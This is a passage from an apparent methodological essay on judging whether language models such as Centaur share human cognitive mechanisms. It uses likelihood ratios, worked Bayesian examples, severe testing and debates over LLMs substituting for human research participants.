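Shared vocabulary is unlikely to fully explain these results, although tasks in the same domain do share words. Social problems mention people and feelings, for example, and physical ones mention objects and materials. To check whether vocabulary was enough, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can represent such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. They also found that the overlap between neurons carried information beyond the prompts' similarity in meaning.

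The result for language seems to conflict with Hanna and colleagues' finding that circuits for different tasks on the form of language shared few parts. The choice of tasks may partly explain the difference. Three of the eight language tasks in Han and colleagues' set are variants of one rule, that "this" goes with a singular noun and "these" with a plural one, and variants of a rule are likely to use the same neurons. The two teams also studied different models.

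Han and colleagues conclude that this organisation "mirrors that of the human brain", but they collected no data from people. They assigned each task to a brain network based on earlier research, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been directly tested against brain responses. They have good evidence that the models' neurons specialise by domain, but they partly assume the correspondence with the brain.

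Even a perfect correspondence would not show whether the model and the person use the same representation. A model might add 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a memorised last digit, while a person carries the 1, and both would count as using their formal-reasoning systems. Han and colleagues suggest using the overlap between a model's neurons to predict which brain networks a new task will engage, then scanning people as they do the task. The scans would supply the human data that the comparison lacks, but they would still show only which networks the task uses.

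## How should the different kinds of evidence be weighed together?

A model and a person can make the same errors and use the same cues without sharing a mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce matching data. If the mechanism were the same, we would expect a match, but researchers often reason in the other direction and conclude from a match that the mechanism is the same. Guest and Martin (2023) point out this error in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*. They give the example of two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one run by clockwork and the other by a chip. Opening the digital clock would not show anyone how the gears in the other one work.

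Treating a match between a network and a human as proof that they are similar is a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin add that researchers apply this rule inconsistently, because they rarely treat a failure to match as proof of difference. For example, changes to a photograph that people can't see may cause an image-recognition network to label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers usually conclude from such a failure that the network needs different training or a better design.

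A match can make it more probable that two mechanisms are the same, though it can't prove it. How much more probable depends on how likely the match would be if the mechanisms were different. A wet street, for example, is poor evidence of rain in a town where someone cleans the streets every morning, because the street would be wet anyway.

### How much a match is worth

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the result if the two representations are the same, divided by its probability if they differ. By Bayes' theorem,

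odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model's error profile would match people's 90 per cent of the time if the representations were the same and 30 per cent of the time if they differed. A match then triples the odds that the representations are the same (0.9/0.3 = 3), while a mismatch divides those odds by seven (0.1/0.7 = 1/7). A mismatch would therefore be stronger evidence against the claim than a match would be for it.

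Guest and Martin warn that moving from logic to probability doesn't remove the problem. They are right that someone still has to estimate how often different mechanisms would produce the match. If they would nearly always produce it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the match provides almost no evidence of a shared mechanism.

Figures in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) show how this can happen. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. If a single model had both rates, it would be about as likely to show a significant effect whether or not the human study had found one (a ratio of 0.81/0.83, or about 1). The true ratio may be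 somewhat higher, because some of the original studies were probably too small to detect real effects. Still, anyone who looked only at the 81 per cent would badly overestimate how strongly the model's results support an effect in people.

### A worked example

Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 4, a 20 per cent chance, that adults and a certain model compare two-digit numbers using both a compressed number line and the units digits. Researchers then find that the model makes the same pattern of errors as people, relies on the same cues when cues conflict, and has activations whose geometry resembles that of human data. They also use the model's circuit to predict a new pattern of difficulty, which an experiment confirms in people. The ratios below are invented for illustration.

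| Evidence | Ratio by itself | Odds so far, if independent | Ratio given the rows above | Odds so far, if the first three share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error profile | 3 | 0.75 to 1 | 3 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Cue conflict | 3 | 2.25 to 1 | 1.1 | 0.83 to 1 |
| Geometry | 1.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 1.06 | 0.87 to 1 |
| Circuit-based prediction | 6 | 20 to 1 | 6 | 5 to 1 |

If the results are independent, multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95 per cent. But training on human text could have taught the model people's habits without giving it their representation. Suppose this explains most cases in which a model with a different representation matches people's errors. The same training would usually make these models match on cues too, say 82 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a model with the same representation. Once we know the errors match, a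 match on cues multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.82, or about 1.1. The first three results together then multiply the odds by about 3.5 instead of 13.5, and the final odds are about 5 to 1, or 84 per cent.

Centaur's fit to people's choices and its fit to their response times are an example of dependent evidence. Binz and colleagues predicted response times from the spread of Centaur's choice probabilities. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo and colleagues object that this spread contains no information beyond the probabilities themselves, which Centaur learned from people. Counting the two fits as separate results would therefore count much the same evidence twice.

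The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. If we had started at 1 to 20, the dependent evidence would have brought us only to about even. People will start from different odds if they disagree about how many mechanisms could perform the task, or if they state the claim at different levels of detail. A less detailed claim starts with better odds, but we learn less if it turns out to be true.

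### What raises or lowers each ratio

An error profile is stronger evidence when few other mechanisms would produce it, so the unit-decade compatibility effect would have a higher likelihood ratio than the distance effect. Training a model on human choices weakens both as evidence by moving their ratios towards 1.

A cue conflict provides stronger evidence if the model changes how much weight it gives each cue where people do, for instance between English and Italian. Geometry has a low ratio in the example, but researchers could raise it by choosing numbers whose size and frequency aren't correlated.

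The prediction from the circuit has the highest ratio because the researchers made it before they collected the human data, and few other accounts would have led them to expect the result. The ratio would fall if a rival theory made the same prediction, as dependency locality theory partly did for Lakretz and colleagues' nested sentences, or if the model had learned the pattern from human text.

Selective publication can weaken any of these ratios. Suppose five teams each run an independent error-profile test with the probabilities above, but only teams that find a match publish. If the representations are the same, at least one team will almost certainly find a match. If the representations differ, the chance that at least one team finds a match is still 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Seeing at least one published match therefore has a ratio of 1.2 instead of 3.

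### Severe tests and concrete rivals

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argued in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023) that researchers who compare neural networks with people pay too little attention to severe testing. Mayo states the minimum requirement in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026): data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of exposing any flaws in the claim. A likelihood ratio gives the same result, because systems that differ from people would pass such a test about as often as systems that don't.

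Mayo describes an experiment in which people and image-recognition networks were trained to sort objects whose category depended on how their parts were arranged. Both seemed to learn the task, but when the experimenters rearranged the parts, for instance by moving the top part to the bottom, only the people changed their answers. The networks had apparently learned the parts alone, which further tests on objects of the original kind would never have revealed.

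Bowers replied to Mayo's post with a similar complaint about Centaur. Its developers had tested how well it predicted withheld data, but had not manipulated the materials to test a hypothesis. When his team did, Centaur produced accurate responses in a reaction-time task in 1 millisecond, or in any other time they asked for. According to Bowers, an editor at *Nature* declined to publish the critique, partly on the grounds that Centaur is not a theory and shouldn't be expected to replicate people in extreme situations. Bowers has the stronger argument, since a test of short-term memory is hardly extreme. But Centaur's failures on memory and timing refute only claims about those abilities, and don't show whether the model weighs up a gamble as people do.

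A severe test needs a specific rival hypothesis, because "the representations differ" covers too many mechanisms to make any result probable or improbable. Ku and colleagues describe a finding that suggests one. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent of the time if it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. If people also did better with 30, because they count in tens, the match would be about as likely if the model simply favoured common numerals as if it shared the human representation, giving a likelihood ratio of about 1. Comparing 24 with 23 would be more informative, because "24" is probably the more common numeral but counting in tens makes it no easier to reach.

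It also helps to know that the rival differs from people. Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur on the two-step task, in which a player chooses one of two rockets, lands on one of two planets and picks an alien who may have treasure. They gave five ordinary language models a document about the task's rewards. The models' average scores imply probabilities of 56 to 58 per cent for the human choices, compared with 60 per cent for Centaur and 54 per cent for a purpose-built psychological model. Da Pelo and colleagues take this as evidence that a good fit doesn't require a human-like mechanism.

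That conclusion is correct, but this comparison adds little support for it. The competing models are also language models, and nobody has shown that they represent the task differently from Centaur or from people. When the team removed information about the current trial's reward from the document, the accuracy of the two models they tested fell to 50 and 51 per cent, about what guessing would give. The good fit therefore seems to have depended on outcomes that the participants learned only after choosing.

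### Adding up evidence or requiring every pass

One can either combine the results of all the tests or accept the claim only if it passes every test, as in Jia's L-PACT. Suppose there are four independent tests, and that a true claim passes each one 90 per cent of the time and a false claim 30 per cent of the time. Requiring every pass would let through fewer than 1 per cent of false claims, but it would reject 34 per cent of true ones. It would also reject a claim with three passes and one failure, even though that evidence favours the claim. Each pass is 3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and a failure is 1/7 as likely, so together the four results are 3 × 3 × 3 × 1/7, or about 3.9, times as likely if the claim is true.

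Adding up scores has the opposite risk, because a high score on an easy measure can hide a failure on an essential one. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) compared language models with programs built to model how people understand analogies and metaphors. The language models scored 0.109 out of 1 for using human-like structures, but 0.5 for the range of tasks they could do, by far the highest score. When every measure had equal weight, they overtook one of the purpose-built programs. Multiplying likelihood ratios limits this problem, since a few modest passes cannot make up for a failure with a ratio of one in a thousand.

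A sensible compromise is to require a model to pass a test only when the claim entails that it will. If a model compares numbers by their positions on a line, changing a number's position on that line should change the answer. An unambiguous failure on this test would refute the claim, even if the model's geometry looked human. The claim does not entail that the model will predict noisy brain recordings well, so poor predictions should only make the claim less likely.

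### One score for Centaur

Da Pelo and colleagues propose to combine the evidence in a single number. They used a scheme called the Minimal Cognitive Grid to score Centaur on the two-step task:

| Part of the score | Weight | Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Structure: does it have the mechanisms that a theory attributes to people? | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Generality: how many kinds of ability does it cover? | 0.25 | 0.37 |
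| Performance match: does it choose and err as people do? | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Total | | 0.42 |

The structure score comes from four yes-or-no judgements: whether the system learns step by step from feedback, whether it plans using knowledge of which rocket usually goes to which planet, whether it keeps information in memory, and whether its memory has human-like limits. Centaur received credit only for keeping information in memory. Raising or lowering the weights by 30 per cent left the total between 0.32 and 0.51.

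The scheme makes its assumptions explicit and prevents an excellent behavioural match from settling the question alone. But the yes-or-no judgements affect the result more than the weights do. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for learning from feedback because its weights stay fixed during the task. However, each new reward enters the transcript that Centaur reads, so its activations could keep an estimate that changes after every trial. They also gave it no credit for planning because it has no explicit table of rockets and planets, but they didn't use probes or patching to look for an implicit one. If Centaur passed on both points, its total would rise to about 0.75.

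The judgements also assume that a particular theory of human learning is correct, so the structure score measures agreement with that theory. Generality is an odd thing to include when the question is about a single task, because full marks for sensory and motor abilities would add 0.125 to the total even if Centaur still chose rockets in exactly the same way. The team left response times out because they had no suitable data. The separate parts are therefore more informative than the total of 0.42, which is not a 42 per cent chance that Centaur works like a person.

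### A scale of claims

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by stating which kind of sameness they claim. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each claim.

| Claim | Evidence about the model | Evidence about people |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Answers to new items | Answers to the same items in the same form |
| Same profile | Errors or difficulty, item by item, on items that separate rival mechanisms | The same measures, and how much individuals differ |
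| Same cues | Answers when cues conflict | Answers to the same conflicts |
| Same algorithm at a stated grain | Interventions that identify the steps | A well-supported theory with the same steps, and a new prediction that people confirm |
| Same format | Interventions that separate one code from another | Behaviour or recordings that separate the same codes |

The claims generally become harder to support further down the table, but they don't form a strict hierarchy. Two systems can rely on the same cues and still have different error profiles because one is noisier. They can also share a format, such as a compressed line, but use it in different procedures. For the last two claims, the evidence about humans is usually weaker than the evidence about the model, so researchers often have to make the claim conditional on a theory of the human mechanism.

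Richardson and colleagues judge Centaur to be at most weakly equivalent to people, which is the first row of the table. There is some evidence for the second row. In the two-step task, some people plan using what they know about the rockets, while others mostly repeat whatever was last rewarded. When Centaur made its own choices, it produced a similar mix of players. But its training included the two-step task, so the match is weak evidence for any row below the second.

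### The standard for each purpose

The strength of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If wrongly accepting a claim would do ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, we should accept it only when the odds in its favor are above 10 to 1. The worked example would meet that standard if its pieces of evidence were independent, but not if the first three results shared a cause. The kind of claim needed also depends on the purpose.

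A forecaster needs only the first row of the table, because a good record on similar questions is enough for forecasting, whatever the mechanism. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics. The models were right 78 per cent of the time, but were less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Knowing the mechanism would mainly help in situations too new for any record to cover.

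Researchers disagree more about replacing experimental participants with language models. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend the practice in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They cite a study in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in the effects of 70 survey experiments, adjusted for measurement error. In another study, simulations based on interviews with 1,052 people predicted their survey answers 85 per cent as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues consider simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

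Anthis and colleagues also acknowledge serious problems. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. Anthis and colleagues use "alienness" to mean human-like output from mechanisms unlike ours, and note that it matters more in cognitive psychology than in fields such as macroeconomics, which need less detail about individual minds.

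Lin (2025), in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, rejects replacing human participants with language models. Two of the six fallacies are treating a match with human data as an explanation of human behaviour and using a model's data in place of human evidence. Lin still accepts models as tools for role-play, quick tests of hypotheses and computational modelling, provided that researchers check the output against human data. In practice, this position is fairly close to that of Anthis and colleagues. Both would let a researcher try an experiment on a model first, but would not treat a good match as proof of a human-like mechanism.

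Hullman and colleagues describe a way to use simulated answers in a final study without assuming that models and people are interchangeable. Suppose a model predicts that 62 per cent of 10,000 simulated people will support a policy. For 500 real participants, it predicts 60 per cent support, but only 54 per cent support the policy. In its simplest form, the method subtracts this 6-point error from 62 per cent to give an estimate of 56 per cent. This works whatever mechanism produced the model's answers, as long as the 500 people represent the population of interest. The estimate is more precise when the model predicts individual answers better.

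*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) adds an equivalence test, in which researchers must show that the remaining error is smaller than a margin they set in advance. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small study will often miss one. The method covers averages and differences between groups, but not the spread of individual responses or the interpretation of free text. Safety-critical claims still need independent human validation.

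To explain human cognition with a language model, researchers need to show that the model uses at least the same algorithm as people at a stated level of detail, and the same format if the explanation depends on it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A model used as a research tool, for instance to classify text, needs a check that it does that job well, while one that stands in for a mind needs much fuller validation against several kinds of evidence that could conflict.

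People who read a model's internal states in human terms, for example as doubt or an intention to deceive, need evidence about what those states represent and how the model uses them. Behaviour alone is a poor guide because people readily see minds in things. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines a rule that some scientists recommend as a safeguard: behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive capacity (it has a likelihood ratio of 1) unless the system also has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. The rule is reasonable if we know the feature is absent, but often we don't, and then the behaviour may itself be a reason to look for it.

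A safety team might investigate a model based on its behaviour alone, since missing a real capacity to deceive could be far worse than investigating unnecessarily. Giving an internal state a human name requires more evidence. If researchers call a pattern of activations "doubt", others will expect the model to check its answer more often and accept correction more readily when the pattern is strong. Researchers can test each expectation separately by strengthening or weakening the pattern.
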